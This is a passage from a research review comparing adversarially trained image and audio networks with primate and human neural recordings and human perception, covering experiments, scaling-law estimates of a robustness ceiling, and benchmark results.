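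This straightening seems to come from adversarial training for classification, not from robustness in general. Harrington and colleagues did not find it in networks built to withstand blur, noise or small shifts. A network with a front end modelled on the primary visual cortex resisted some attacks, but its later layers made the path more curved. Adversarial training also had little effect on straightness in networks that label every pixel of a scene, where the output has to change as objects move. Straightness is also a limited test of human likeness, since a network could represent a video of a dog as a perfectly straight path and still label every frame "cat".

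The clearest advantage for a robust network comes from a study of hearing. In *Universally Controversial Stimuli Reveal that Adversarial Robustness Improves DNN Prediction Accuracy*, Skrill, Feather and Norman-Haignere (2025) compared an ordinary and a robust version of a network that recognises spoken words. They used each version to predict responses in the human auditory cortex, measured with fMRI, which tracks blood flow in small blocks of brain tissue called voxels. With natural sounds, both versions predicted the responses about equally well, and their predictions were too similar for the recordings to show which was better.

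The researchers therefore synthesised sounds for which the predictions would be unrelated. For each voxel $i$, they minimised

$$\mathrm{cov}(E_i^{S},E_i^{R})^2+\tfrac12\sum_{m\in\{S,R\}}\big(\mathrm{var}(E_i^{m})-V_i\big)^2,$$

added up over all voxels. $E_i^{S}$ and $E_i^{R}$ are the responses predicted from the standard (ordinary) and robust versions. The first term pushes the covariance between them towards zero. The second pushes the variance of each towards a high target $V_i$, so that the responses will be large enough to measure.

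Six new listeners then heard both kinds of sound in the scanner. With the synthetic sounds, the robust version predicted responses slightly better than it had with natural ones, while the ordinary version's accuracy fell almost to zero. This held in nearly every voxel of the auditory cortex. Skrill and colleagues tested only one pair of networks. In the title of a 2026 preprint, the same researchers also report a substantial improvement.

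The hearing result doesn't conflict with the near-chance agreement on images, because it compares a robust network with an ordinary one rather than with another listener. In the digit experiments, people likewise agreed more with a robust network than with an ordinary one, although no model fully predicted their answers.

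## Recordings from the brain under adversarial perturbations

Experiments that ask people for an answer can miss changes in brain activity that never affect the answer. Electrodes and brain scanners can detect some of these changes.

### Attacking single sites in a monkey's visual cortex

Guo and colleagues recorded from 21 sites in a monkey's inferior temporal cortex (IT), each of which picked up the activity of several neighbouring neurons. They defined the adversarial sensitivity of site $i$ as

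$$\tilde s_i(\varepsilon)=\frac{1}{\sigma_i}\,\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_2\le\varepsilon}\big|r_i(x)-r_i(x+\delta)\big|\Big],$$

where $r_i(x)$ is the site's response to photograph $x$ and $\sigma_i$ is the standard deviation of its responses to many clean photographs. Dividing by $\sigma_i$ makes it possible to compare neurons, which fire a certain number of spikes per second, with network units, whose activity has no natural scale.

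To find the most effective perturbation δ, the researchers needed a model of each site. They built one over six days by repeating four steps:

1. Take a robust ResNet-50 trained at an L2 budget of 2 and give it one output for each site. On the first day, the weights of these outputs are random.
2. For each site, use PGD on this model to find one perturbation that raises the predicted response and another that lowers it. Keep the one with the larger predicted effect.
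3. Show the clean and perturbed photographs to the monkey for 100 milliseconds each, and count the spikes between 70 and 170 milliseconds after each one appears.
4. Train the whole model on the new recordings, and start the next day with new photographs.

On the last day, Guo and colleagues compared the IT sites with units in the last hidden layer of three networks, using the same range of perturbation sizes. Units in an ordinary ResNet-50 changed by more than ten times their normal variation. The IT sites were about a tenth as sensitive as these units, but slightly more sensitive than units in two robust networks trained at an L2 budget of 3. The responses of all 21 sites changed more as the perturbations grew from an L2 norm of 1 to 10, so the result didn't depend on a few unusual neurons. Random noise and blends with other photographs had much weaker effects, which may be why earlier experiments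 had not revealed this sensitivity.

The figure for the monkey is a lower bound partly because the researchers attacked the sites through a model, whereas they attacked the network units directly and kept the best of 100 attempts. They also chose a cautious way to average the results. Spike counts vary from one viewing to the next, so the average absolute difference between two responses is above zero even if the perturbation does nothing. To avoid counting this noise as an effect, they calculated

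$$\frac1M\sum_{j=1}^{M}\mathrm{sign}\big(f_i(x_j)-f_i(x_j+\delta_j)\big)\,\big(r_i(x_j)-r_i(x_j+\delta_j)\big),$$

where $f_i$ is the previous day's model of the site and $M$ is the number of photographs. A change in the predicted direction adds to the total, and a change in the opposite direction reduces it. Random variation therefore cancels out, but so do real effects whenever the model gets the direction wrong.

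Better attacks on these neural sites could only strengthen the conclusion that the robust networks' units were at least as robust as the sites. How far this conclusion applies to brains in general is less certain, because the sites came from a tiny part of IT, each site pooled several neurons but was compared with single network units, and the robust networks had been trained against the same kind of L2 perturbation used in the test.

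Guo and colleagues also showed that small perturbations can change which pictures a site responds to most. One site responded strongly to pressure gauges and weakly to dogs. A perturbation with an L2 norm of 2.5 made it respond to dogs as strongly as it normally did to gauges. The paper gives the average size needed for this kind of reversal across 17 sites as 4.0 in one passage and slightly over 2.5 in another. With perturbations of size 10, photographs from the categories that had driven the sites least produced an average of 310 spikes per second, compared with 216 for clean photographs from the categories that had driven them most. The perturbed photographs usually didn't look like anything from the latter categories.

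### Why sensitive neurons need not fool the animal

Guo and colleagues called this an apparent paradox, because vision seems robust while the neurons it depends on are not. They suggested that object recognition in primates may be less robust than it seems, or that an unknown mechanism corrects the errors, either across the IT population or in a later brain area.

Lonnqvist, Machiraju and Herzog (2022), in *A comment on Guo et al. (2022)*, replied that there is no paradox unless a few neurons determine the category. If the monkey was not fooled, as they assume, the experiment shows that IT does not use a sparse code in which each category depends on a small number of neurons. They add that robust individual neurons are neither necessary nor sufficient for a robust system.

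Arithmetic supports both points. Suppose a later brain area identifies the category from the average of 1,000 sites. If a perturbation shifts one site by three standard deviations, the average moves by only 0.003 standard deviations. If it shifts every site by 0.1 in the harmful direction, the average also moves by 0.1. Random variation in the average is only about 0.03 when the sites vary independently, so this perturbation could change the category even though each site changes only slightly. Spreading a category over many neurons therefore protects an animal from attacks on one neuron, but not from an attack on the combined signal.

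The assumption that the monkey was not fooled is plausible but untested, because the monkey only had to keep its eyes still and never reported what it saw. People could not detect perturbations with an L2 norm of 1, but this is weak evidence about perturbations with a norm of 10. People start to change their answers at about that size when a robust network guides the perturbation towards another category.

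### Shifting a pattern across several sites

In a 2025 experiment on three monkeys, Gaziv and colleagues tried to push groups of about ten IT sites at once into patterns of activity chosen in advance. On the first day, they recorded responses to at least 10,000 photographs and fitted a robust ResNet-50 to them. Overnight, they computed perturbations for new photographs and tested them on the second day.

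If a perturbation changes the activity of $n$ sites by the vector $\Delta$, and the unit vector $\hat u$ is the chosen pattern, the intended and unintended effects are

$$\text{intended}=\Delta\cdot\hat u,\qquad \text{unintended}=\frac{\big\|\Delta-(\Delta\cdot\hat u)\,\hat u\big\|_2}{\sqrt{n-1}} .$$

The attack maximised the first and penalised the second when it exceeded a limit. Across four experiments with ten patterns each, the intended shift averaged 2.7 standard deviations. This is large, since four standard deviations cover roughly the whole range of a site's responses to natural photographs. When the researchers tried to excite just one site in a group of seven, they reached 3.5 to 5.4 standard deviations for three example sites, and the other sites changed little on average.

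The intended shift was about 2.6 times the unintended one, but in this ratio the unintended change is first divided by $\sqrt{n-1}$, where $n$ is the number of sites. With ten sites and an intended shift of 2.7 standard deviations, the unintended change was about 2.7/2.6 ≈ 1.0 standard deviation in each of nine unwanted directions, or about 3.1 overall. On a typical single photograph, the unintended change was therefore slightly larger than the intended one. Its direction varied between photographs, so averaging over them made the control more precise and raised the ratio to 4.9.

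The method also worked on rapid sequences of image crops that imitated the view of a person looking around a scene. The researchers divided the letters "MIT" into 11 columns and used each column as a target pattern for six sites. The letters were recognisable in a plot of the recorded changes. Each photograph needed its own perturbation because the model predicted that no single one would work on all of them.

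This answers part of the objection by Lonnqvist and colleagues. Image perturbations can shift a coordinated pattern of responses across several sites, as well as the response of a single site. But ten sites are a tiny sample of an area with about 10 million neurons, and the patterns were arbitrary rather than ones that distinguish a dog from a cat. The monkeys again only kept their eyes still, and the researchers left testing the effects on perception to future work.

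Gaziv and colleagues describe the perturbations as nearly imperceptible, but only from looking at the images. Their stated objective limits side effects on neurons but not the size of the perturbation. If the perturbations are hard to see, many different states of IT may produce much the same percept, as the researchers suggest. That fits the position of Lonnqvist and colleagues better than the idea that primate vision is fragile.

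In *Model-Guided Microstimulation Steers Primate Visual Behavior* (2025), researchers used a model to choose where to electrically stimulate high-level visual cortex in two macaques doing a recognition task. The stimulation changed the animals' choices, and the changes correlated strongly with the model's predictions for each site. Unlike recordings alone, this provides direct causal evidence that activity in high-level visual cortex can affect behaviour. However, an electric current may create patterns of activity that no image could, so the result doesn't show that a small image perturbation would change the same choices.

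### Decoding a category from neurons

Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *Fooling the primate brain with minimal, targeted image manipulation*, tested whether altered pictures move neural activity from one category to another. They recorded in two monkeys from face patches, clusters of IT neurons that respond strongly to faces. They trained a simple classifier, or decoder, to tell from this activity whether the monkey was looking at a human or a monkey face. It was about 98% accurate on new, unaltered pictures.

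They altered human faces in several ways to resemble monkey faces and showed the results to the monkeys and to online participants. The changes had L2 norms from about 21 to about 43, according to Guo and colleagues' conversion. Perturbations computed on 14 ordinary networks had almost no effect on neurons or people, even at the largest size, where the changes are easy to see. Perturbations computed on a network fitted to 22 face-patch neurons had more effect. At the largest size, the decoder classified 19% of these pictures as monkey faces, and people classified 64% of them that way.

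The control pictures show that a decoder's output can be misleading. One method used an image generator to turn human faces into monkey faces, and the decoder classified 21% of the results as monkeys. When Yuan and colleagues added the same changes upside down, people did not see monkeys in the pictures, but the decoder still classified 16% as monkeys, which was not significantly fewer. When the researchers started from monkey faces, simply degrading the picture often made the decoder classify it as human. A decoder trained on clean pictures has to assign even an unfamiliar pattern of activity to some category, and that category need not match what the animal sees.

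For individual pictures, the effects on monkey neurons and on human choices were correlated about as strongly as they could be, given the variation between individuals. This is some evidence that the recorded activity relates to perception. But the neurons and the choices came from different species, so the study can't show that a monkey whose neurons changed also saw a different face.

Yuan and colleagues also estimated how large a change to a picture must be to succeed half the time. They measured the size of the change as the mean squared difference in pixel value on the 0–255 scale. The table adds the equivalent L2 norm for a 224×224 colour image.

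| Direction of change | People: mean squared change (L2 norm) | Networks: mean squared change (L2 norm) |
|---|---|---|
| Human face to monkey face | 750 (42) | 2.1 (2.2) |
| Monkey face to human face | 550 (36) | 4.3 (3.2) |
| Random noise pattern to human face | 70 (13) | 5,310 (111) |

Yuan and colleagues report that the networks' thresholds for the two face changes were over 100 times lower than people's. Because their measure squares each change, the thresholds differ by a factor of only 11 to 19 in L2 norm. They accept that they probably overestimated the gap, since they could optimise pictures much more easily for networks than for people.

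The last row reverses the usual result, but for reasons that have little to do with robustness. People readily see faces in noise, and the instructions told them to look for faces. The networks had to rate "human face" above 1,000 other categories, and the attack on them failed to find perturbations as small as the change made by replacing the image with a photograph of a face.

### Scanning people

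Researchers can use fMRI to scan the people whose perception they are studying, but each measurement averages over a very large number of neurons and several seconds. They usually compare patterns of activity across a brain area. They calculate how different the patterns are for every pair of images, often as one minus their correlation, and collect the results in a table. They can then compare the tables for clean and perturbed images, or for a brain and a network, without matching voxels to network units.

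Han, Yoon and colleagues (2019), in *Representation of white- and black-box adversarial examples in deep neural networks*, scanned the brains of 14 people while they viewed 48 pictures of faces and objects in four versions. One version was clean, two had perturbations that made the network VGG19 classify the pictures as "gibbon", and one had random noise. Participants pressed a button when two pictures in a row were both living things or both objects. Their accuracy was between 96.6% and 99.2% for every version, and the differences were not significant.

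Han and colleagues compared tables of brain activity with the network's table for clean pictures. In several visual areas, the brain tables for adversarially perturbed pictures correlated significantly with the network's, but those for clean pictures and random noise did not. They concluded that the visual cortex may represent adversarial perturbations differently from random noise even though people are unaware of it, and that a later stage may correct the effect.

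Their evidence for this is weak. If the scans had captured the 48 pictures well, activity for clean pictures should have resembled activity for the same pictures with noise added, but the correlations between them were slightly negative. Each participant saw each version of a picture only twice, and the researchers note that the signal quality was low. They also presented each version in separate scanning runs, so differences between runs could be mistaken for differences between perturbations. The behavioural task was too easy to reveal subtle effects, because an animal that looked slightly more like a gibbon would still be a living thing.

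In *Dissociable Neural Representations of Adversarially Perturbed Images in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2021) made two adversarial images to match each of 40 photographs. The first was the photograph with slight noise added, which made AlexNet mislabel it. The second looked like meaningless noise to people, but AlexNet gave it the photograph's label with over 99% confidence. Three people viewed all 120 images in a brain scanner.

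In all three people and all five visual areas, the slightly noisy photographs evoked activity much more similar to that evoked by the originals than the meaningless images did. The pattern therefore matched what people saw, not AlexNet's labels. In AlexNet, the meaningless images became more similar to the originals in later layers, but only at the output were they more similar than the slightly noisy photographs.

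Zhang and colleagues interpret this as a link between representation and perception that the brain has and AlexNet lacks. But a slightly noisy photograph also has nearly the same pixels as the original, so an area that responded only to edges and contrast would produce the same result. Most of the areas they measured are early visual areas, which respond strongly to edges and contrast. To separate the two explanations, they would have needed pairs of images with similar pixels that people put in different categories.

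The researchers had also used gradients to make less visible perturbations, but didn't use them in the scanner because participants would effectively have seen the same picture twice. The experiment therefore provides no evidence about perturbations that people can't detect.

### Attacking a model of the human brain

Another approach, which needs no new scans, is to attack a model fitted to existing ones. In *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes*, McNeal and Ratan Murty (2025) used recordings from four people who had each seen the same 1,000 pictures three times. They focused on brain regions that respond most to faces, bodies or scenes. For each of 14 standard networks and several robust ones, they found the weighted combination of the network's activity that best predicted each voxel's response. They then searched for perturbations that changed the prediction.

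The models predicted the recorded responses about equally well but differed greatly in how easily a perturbation changed their predictions. Perturbations with an L2 norm of 5 drastically changed the predictions of models built on ordinary networks but affected models built on robust networks much less. Perturbations generated using one ordinary model also had little effect on the others. Two models can therefore fit the same brain data equally well while relying on different features of the image.

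McNeal and Ratan Murty then enlarged the perturbations until each model's prediction had changed by the same amount. Perturbations made on robust models had to be larger, transferred better to other models, and changed the picture in ways that people can interpret. Those aimed at the face region made pictures look more face-like or less face-like, and some of those aimed at the scene region turned people into parts of the background.

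The results are predictions about the brain, because the researchers did not scan anyone looking at these pictures. The researchers also assume that a good brain model should not react to a change people can't see. Guo and colleagues' recordings cast doubt on that assumption, because IT sites responded to perturbations that people could not detect. A voxel might still be more stable than a small group of neurons, since opposite changes in its many neurons can cancel out. Showing whether the stable models are right would require new scans.

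Recordings from monkeys test the same idea more directly. Prince (2025) fitted an ordinary and a robust ResNet-50 to IT neurons. The networks predicted the neurons' responses to natural images about equally well, but images designed with the robust network controlled the neurons better, and results from a second monkey were consistent. According to *Feature accentuation along the encoding axes of IT neurons uncovers hidden differences*, the robust network's images strengthened whole contours, such as the curves of a face, while the ordinary network's mostly changed textures such as fur.

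*Talk at VSS2025 Symposium Model-optimized stimuli* (2025) describes images for which the two networks made opposite predictions, much like the controversial stimuli that researchers have shown to people. The neurons fired more when the robust network predicted a stronger response and the ordinary one a weaker response, and less when the predictions were reversed. Skrill and colleagues found a similar advantage for a robust network in the human auditory cortex. Both results suggest that adversarial training removes some features that the brain does not use, even though they help a network predict brain responses to natural images or sounds.

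*A Regression Theory of Dissociation between Brain Prediction and Control* (Wang, Prince and colleagues, 2026) refers to a more systematic evaluation by Prince, Wang, Fel, Jagadeesh and others, which also found that accurate prediction does not guarantee control. These experiments measure success by how neurons fire, so they can identify which network better describes IT. They can't show whether the monkey saw something different. To test that, researchers would need to record from the same neurons while the animal reported what it saw.

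## How people score on the images that defeat robust networks

A robust accuracy of 100% is a sensible goal only if people would also give every perturbed image its original label. Since nobody can run a white-box attack on a person, "human level" on an L∞ benchmark has to mean people's accuracy on images perturbed to fool a network. Bartoldson and colleagues estimated in 2024 that people would get almost one in ten of these images wrong for CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

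### A ceiling near 90%

Bartoldson and colleagues first asked whether larger networks and more training data would eventually solve the benchmark. They trained networks of eight sizes on up to 100 million synthetic images each and fitted a scaling law, a formula that predicts the loss $L$ from the number of parameters $N$ and the number of training images $D$:

$$L=\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}+E .$$

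The first two terms shrink as the network and the dataset grow, but $E$ remains however large they get. For synthetic images of perfect quality, the fit gave $E=0.48$. Among the trained networks, accuracy under a 40-step PGD attack was close to $1.2575-0.7496L$, so the highest accuracy the law allows is

$$1.2575-0.7496\times0.48\approx 89.8\%.$$

They also used the scaling laws to choose an efficient combination of network size and dataset size. The resulting network had 366 million parameters and trained on 500 million images. It classified 93.68% of clean test images correctly and had a robust accuracy of 73.71% under AutoAttack, about three percentage points above the previous record. Training took over 10²¹ arithmetic operations, partly because each step of adversarial training requires about nine times as many operations as an ordinary training step.

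Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that reaching human performance would take roughly 10³⁰ operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading chips of the time. With the published parameters, their scaling law gives an accuracy of about 89% at 10³⁰ operations. This is slightly below their estimate for humans, so 10³⁰ is better read as the point where the curve has almost flattened than as where networks match human performance.

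The ceiling is also uncertain. A second formula, fitted to a wider range of image qualities, has $E=0.52$, and the same conversion gives a ceiling of about 87%. With images from one of the best real generators used, $E$ is about 0.56 and the ceiling is about 84%. All these figures are extrapolations to hundreds of millions of times more computation than the largest training run used.

### Scoring people on the network's failures

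AutoAttack defeated the network on 2,629 of the 10,000 test images. Three members of the research team sorted the perturbed versions into the ten classes and marked each answer as low or high confidence. They then did the same for the clean versions. The raters didn't see the other 7,371 perturbed images, and the researchers assumed that people would get all of those right. The average rater was right on about 1,675 of the 2,629 images, or 64%, which gives

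$$\frac{7{,}371+1{,}675}{10{,}000}=90.46\%.$$

The perturbations did not cause all of the remaining errors. The 2,629 images include 632 that the network had misclassified even without perturbations, so many were hard to begin with. Bartoldson and colleagues report that the raters scored 25% lower on the perturbed images than on the clean ones. If this means percentage points, the raters got about 300 of the clean versions (11%) wrong. The attack would then account for about 650 of the 954 errors, and lower human accuracy by 6 or 7 points rather than nearly 10.

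The researchers next separated valid images, which people could still recognise as their original class, from invalid ones, which they could not. Three people and GPT-4, a model that accepts both pictures and text, classified the perturbed images. An image counted as valid if at least two of these four raters named its original class, or if one person did so with high confidence. By this rule, 1,902 images were valid and 727 were invalid.

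On 39% of the invalid images, the network and most of the people gave the same wrong answer. These images had gained features of, for example, a bird, a deer or a dog. In the rest, no object was clear.

| Images counted | Network | People (estimated) |
|---|---|---|
| All 10,000 | 73.71% | 90.46% |
| The 9,273 left without the invalid ones | 79.49% | 96.46% |

Removing the invalid images was almost certain to raise both scores. The network had got every invalid image wrong, so removing them reduced the total but not its 7,371 correct answers. The raters' mistakes largely determined which images were removed, and they had been right on only about 14% of those images, compared with 10% for guessing. Removing invalid images therefore brings the estimated human score closer to 100% without narrowing the gap between people and the network, which stayed at about 17 points.

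### What the human estimate depends on

The assumption about the 7,371 unseen images favours people. If people got 3% of those images wrong, their overall score would fall from 90.46% to about 88%. Three raters from one research team are too few to show how much people vary, and these raters knew the images had been attacked. A single confident correct answer makes an image valid, so a larger panel using the same rule would leave fewer images invalid.

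CIFAR-10's low resolution probably makes people more vulnerable. Enlarging a 32-pixel image to 224 pixels turns each original pixel into a 7-by-7 block, and a change of 8/255 in every value then has an L2 norm of about 12.2. In Gaziv and colleagues' experiment with larger photographs, people began to choose the target category at an L2 norm of about 9, so 8/255 is plausibly enough to change some answers on CIFAR-10. Bartoldson and colleagues say that the effect of invalid images on other benchmarks needs further study.

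The human score also depends on which network the attack targeted. Perturbations made on ordinary networks rarely change the name people give an object, while those made on robust networks often do. If the researchers had used images that fooled an ordinary network, people would probably have scored about as well as on clean images. So "human level" may fall as networks become more robust, because the perturbations made on them will mislead people more.

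This makes it hard to interpret the agreement between the scaling law's ceiling and the human score. The ceiling is for attacks on a hypothetical network far more robust than any that exists, whereas the raters saw attacks on a network that was right 73.71% of the time. The researchers caution that the human scores don't show how people would perform if the attack had targeted them. An attack designed for people could only lower the scores, so 90% is closer to an upper limit on human robustness than an estimate of it.

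### Changing the digit while the network's answer stays the same

A network can also fail by keeping its label when people would change theirs. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, searched for such cases on MNIST. For each of 100 handwritten digits, a program slightly rotated and shifted training images of other digits and found the one closest to the original. It used this image to guide changes to the original within the L∞ bound. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand, using an editor that limited the changes.

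Forty people each classified 100 digits, half of them unaltered. The researchers counted an alteration as successful if at least 70% of people chose the same new digit.

| L∞ limit | Altered by the program | Altered by hand |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 (about 77/255) | 21% successful | 26% successful |
| 0.4 (102/255) | 37% successful | 88% successful |

No unaltered digit met this criterion, and all the participants gave the same answer for 98 of the 100 clean digits.

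Robust networks did worse than an ordinary one on the successful images. At a limit of 0.3, the ordinary network gave the new digit that people saw for 33% of the images, while a network adversarially trained at the same limit never did. This comparison uses only about 21 images, but the pattern was similar for other defences. Tramèr and colleagues trained a series of networks at increasing L∞ limits, and networks trained at higher limits agreed with people less often on these images.

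They also tested a network that was mathematically proven to keep the original label on 87% of MNIST test digits under any change of up to 0.4 per pixel. On the program's 100 images at that limit, the network gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people only 63% of the time. On the digits altered by hand, it agreed with people 12% of the time. The proof is correct, but it covers only whether the network keeps the original label, which most people thought was wrong in these cases.

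MNIST makes this kind of excessive stability easy to learn. Most of its pixels are nearly black or white, so a network could round each pixel to black or white, and a change of 0.4 would have no effect. The network could still score well on the test set, which contains no digits drawn in faint grey. A person sees faint grey strokes and reads them as part of the digit.

### The conflict between stability and correct labels

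Tramèr and colleagues explain the conflict in terms of the smallest perturbation that changes the class people see in an image $x$:

$$\varepsilon^*(x)=\min\{\|\delta\| : \text{people assign } x+\delta \text{ to another class}\}.$$

A network that keeps its label for every perturbation up to a budget ε must mislabel at least one image near $x$ if ε is larger than $\varepsilon^*(x)$. A smaller budget avoids this but allows mistakes on larger changes that people would ignore. Under an L∞ or L2 norm, some harmless changes are larger than some that alter the object, so no single budget prevents both kinds of error.

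The researchers replaced a goldfinch in an ImageNet photograph with a pineapple, using a change with an L2 norm of only 19. Random noise with the same norm was imperceptible. A network insensitive to every change of that size would miss the pineapple, and one sensitive to some of them might react to the noise.

A better measure of distance could in principle remove the conflict, but it would have to place every image closer to all images of its own class than to any image of another class. Anyone with such a measure could classify a new image perfectly by comparing it with one labelled example of each class and choosing the closest. Tramèr and colleagues use this argument to prove that finding the measure is as hard as classification itself.

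The MNIST experiments used much larger budgets than the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255, or about 0.03. In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues expected the conflict to appear on other datasets once networks became robust enough. Bartoldson and colleagues' results suggest that it had begun to appear on CIFAR-10 by 2024. On about 280 of their invalid images, the network changed its label to the one most raters chose, and the benchmark counted this as an error. To score 100%, a network would have to disagree with most raters on those images.

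Adversarial training can also directly teach networks to disagree with people. Bartoldson and colleagues show a horse that looks partly like a dog after the ten-step attack they used in training, but the network is still trained to call it a horse. They did not measure how often this happens. Tramèr and colleagues tried to reduce excessive stability by slightly rotating and shifting the training images. This made robust networks agree with people more often, but those trained with large perturbation budgets still did so less often than the ordinary network.

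### Robust accuracy in 2026

The leaderboard has changed little since Bartoldson and colleagues' record. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) reviewed all 186 adversarially trained networks in RobustBench's four main rankings and found that the newest dated from 2024. The table compares the leaders with two other networks from that year.

| Benchmark and L∞ budget | Network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
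|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Bartoldson and colleagues' network | 93.7% | 73.7% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | WideResNet-94-16 with MeanSparse (leader) | 93.6% | 75.3% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | Swin-L with MeanSparse (leader) | 78.8% | 62.1% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | ViT-g/14, trained on DataComp-1B | 83.9% | 71.0% |

MeanSparse modifies a network after adversarial training so that small variations in its internal features have less effect. Its lead may be partly due to the standard attacks not being adapted to it. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, MeanSparse raised a network's robust accuracy under AutoAttack from 42.67% to 44.78%. But RobustBench also lists an attack adapted to MeanSparse that lowers its accuracy to 42.25%, slightly below the unmodified network's score. A similar attack might remove the 1.6-point gain on CIFAR-10, so Bartoldson and colleagues' 73.71% may be the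 more dependable record.

The last network in the table comes from Wang, Li and colleagues' *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024). They trained a large transformer on DataComp-1B, a huge collection of web images, and beat the previous ImageNet record by 11.4 points. Scale therefore still brought large gains on ImageNet in the year that Bartoldson and colleagues judged it an impractical way to reach human performance on CIFAR-10.

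Their human estimate doesn't apply to ImageNet. A change of 4/255 in every value of a 224×224-pixel photograph has an L2 norm of about 6, which is below the level at which Gaziv and colleagues' participants began to choose the target category. Invalid images are therefore probably rarer in ImageNet, and people would probably avoid more of the networks' errors.

Robust networks also remain less accurate on clean images. Bunzel found that the ten most robust networks on CIFAR-10 averaged 5.9 points below the best ordinary one, and the gap on ImageNet was 13.1 points. Part of the ImageNet gap comes from differences in architecture. Across all 30 robust ImageNet networks, the average gap fell from 17.9 points to 8.5 when each was compared with an ordinary network of the same architecture.

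### Multimodal models

GPT-4 correctly classified 44% of the 2,629 perturbed images, compared with 64% for the average person. The attack targeted a different network, so GPT-4 would probably have done worse against perturbations designed to fool it. Bartoldson and colleagues report no GPT-4 score for the clean versions, so some of its errors may be due to the images' small size rather than the attack. In a preliminary test, telling GPT-4 that some images might have been attacked improved its performance by only about 5%.

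This result is dated, because GPT-4 is several generations behind the leading multimodal models of late 2026. More recently, *Same Answer, Different Representations* also reported that most attacks at 8/255 succeeded. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) found that AutoAttack reduced nearly all image classifiers without adversarial training to below 10% accuracy. A multimodal model that processes images with such a network would probably be vulnerable too, unless its developers had added some other protection.

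Outsiders can't easily check this for commercial models. Most of AutoAttack needs gradients, which are computed using a model's parameters, and companies usually keep those private. Researchers can still try perturbations made on other networks, but a model that withstands those may do much worse against a direct attack, as Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network did.

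## Networks built with features of the human visual system

Even a direct attack can overstate a network's robustness if the network masks its gradient. Networks that copy parts of human vision are particularly prone to this because the copied parts often add noise, filter the image or combine many signals. Any of these can make the gradient less useful to the attacker.

### A simulated primary visual cortex

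The primary visual cortex, or V1, is the first area of the cortex to process signals from the eyes. Dapello, Marques and colleagues (2020), in *Simulating a Primary Visual Cortex at the Front of CNNs Improves Robustness*, noticed that networks whose internal activity better matched recordings from primate V1 were also harder to attack. They then built VOneNets, in which a simulated V1 with fixed settings replaces the first layers of an ordinary network. It processes an image in three steps:

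1. Gabor filters scan the image. Each one responds to stripes of a particular width and orientation, and the mix of filters follows measurements of real neurons.
2. Half the channels imitate simple cells, which respond to stripes in an exact position. The other half imitate complex cells, which tolerate small shifts.
3. The simulation adds random noise that grows with a unit's activity, as it does in real neurons.

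For a unit with activity $z$, the output after the last step is

$$z+\frac{1}{a}\,\mathcal N\big(0,\;|az+b|\big),$$

where the constants $a$ and $b$ convert the unit's activity to the number of spikes a V1 neuron fires in 25 milliseconds, and the variance of the noise equals that number.

On a benchmark that combined white-box attacks with common corruptions such as blur, Dapello and colleagues reported that VOneNets outperformed the original networks by 18% and the best competing methods by 3%. Su and Kempe (2023), in *Wavelets Beat Monkeys at Adversarial Robustness*, objected that the attacks were only a sixteenth of the standard strength. They repeated the test on CIFAR-10 with an attack strength of 8/255, using a three-layer network after the simulated V1. They also replaced V1 with wavelet filters, which come from mathematics and physics and need no neural data.

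| Network | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under 20-step PGD | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated V1, neuron-like noise | 58.7% | 9.5% | 27.6% |
| Simulated V1, uniform noise | 63.8% | 0.0% | 5.6% |
| Simulated V1, no noise | 64.4% | 0.9% | 0.0% |
| Wavelet filters, uniform noise | 46.1% | 24.8% | 39.9% |
| Wavelet filters, no noise | 76.4% | 0.04% | 0.01% |
| Adversarial training | 58.1% | 31.5% | 26.2% |

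The simulated V1 scores 9.5% under whichever attack does more damage, plain PGD or AutoAttack, which is about the same as guessing among ten classes. By the same measure, the adversarially trained network scores 26.2%. The wavelet network comes close at 24.8%, but it is 12 points less accurate on clean images. Under AutoAttack alone, the simulated V1 appears slightly more robust than the adversarially trained network, but the lower of the two figures is more reliable. AutoAttack should do at least as much damage as plain PGD, and it did so on the networks without noise. It did much less on the noisy ones, which suggests that the noise obstructed it.

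Most of the simulated V1's small gain depends on noise. Without it, accuracy under PGD falls from 9.5% to 0.9%. Adding noise isn't always enough, though, since uniform noise after the same filters gave no robustness. The neuron-like noise may have worked better because it was stronger, as it also lowered clean accuracy by about five percentage points more than the uniform noise did. The meta-review of Dapello and colleagues' paper at the NeurIPS conference also attributes the greatest benefit to noise.

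According to the survey *Improving deep learning with prior knowledge and cognitive models* (2024), VOneNets gain more from noise during training alone than from noise during testing alone. With no noise at test time, the gradient is the same on every run, so the benefit must come from what the network learned rather than from confusing the attacker. *Neural Population Geometry Reveals the Role of Stochasticity in Robust Perception* (2021), a follow-up to the original VOneNet study, found that noise also made networks for hearing more robust, but somewhat less accurate on clean inputs.

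Later studies of simulated V1 have removed the noise and looked at common corruptions. *Matching the Neuronal Representations of V1 is Necessary to Improve Robustness* (2023) compares filters that follow the biological measurements with filters drawn from a uniform range. *Explicitly Modeling Pre-Cortical Vision with a Neuro-Inspired Front-End Improves CNN Robustness* (2024) adds the processing that takes place before V1. A close match to V1 may matter for blur or bad weather, but the wavelet result shows that a network without a close match can resist attacks better.

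### Gradient masking in a multi-resolution ensemble

Gradient masking can arise in several ways. If a network adds fresh noise on every run, the gradient changes each time, and the attacker's steps partly cancel out. Other operations give a gradient of zero, or one that points away from the nearest misclassified input. Evaluators therefore have to study how a defence works and adapt the attack to it.

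*Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024) describes a multi-resolution ensemble based partly on eye movements. The eyes constantly make tiny involuntary jumps as well as larger movements around a scene, so an object's image keeps shifting on the retina. The image loses detail and colour away from the centre of gaze. Shah and colleagues (2023) copied this loss more directly by blurring images and reducing their colour away from a chosen point of gaze.

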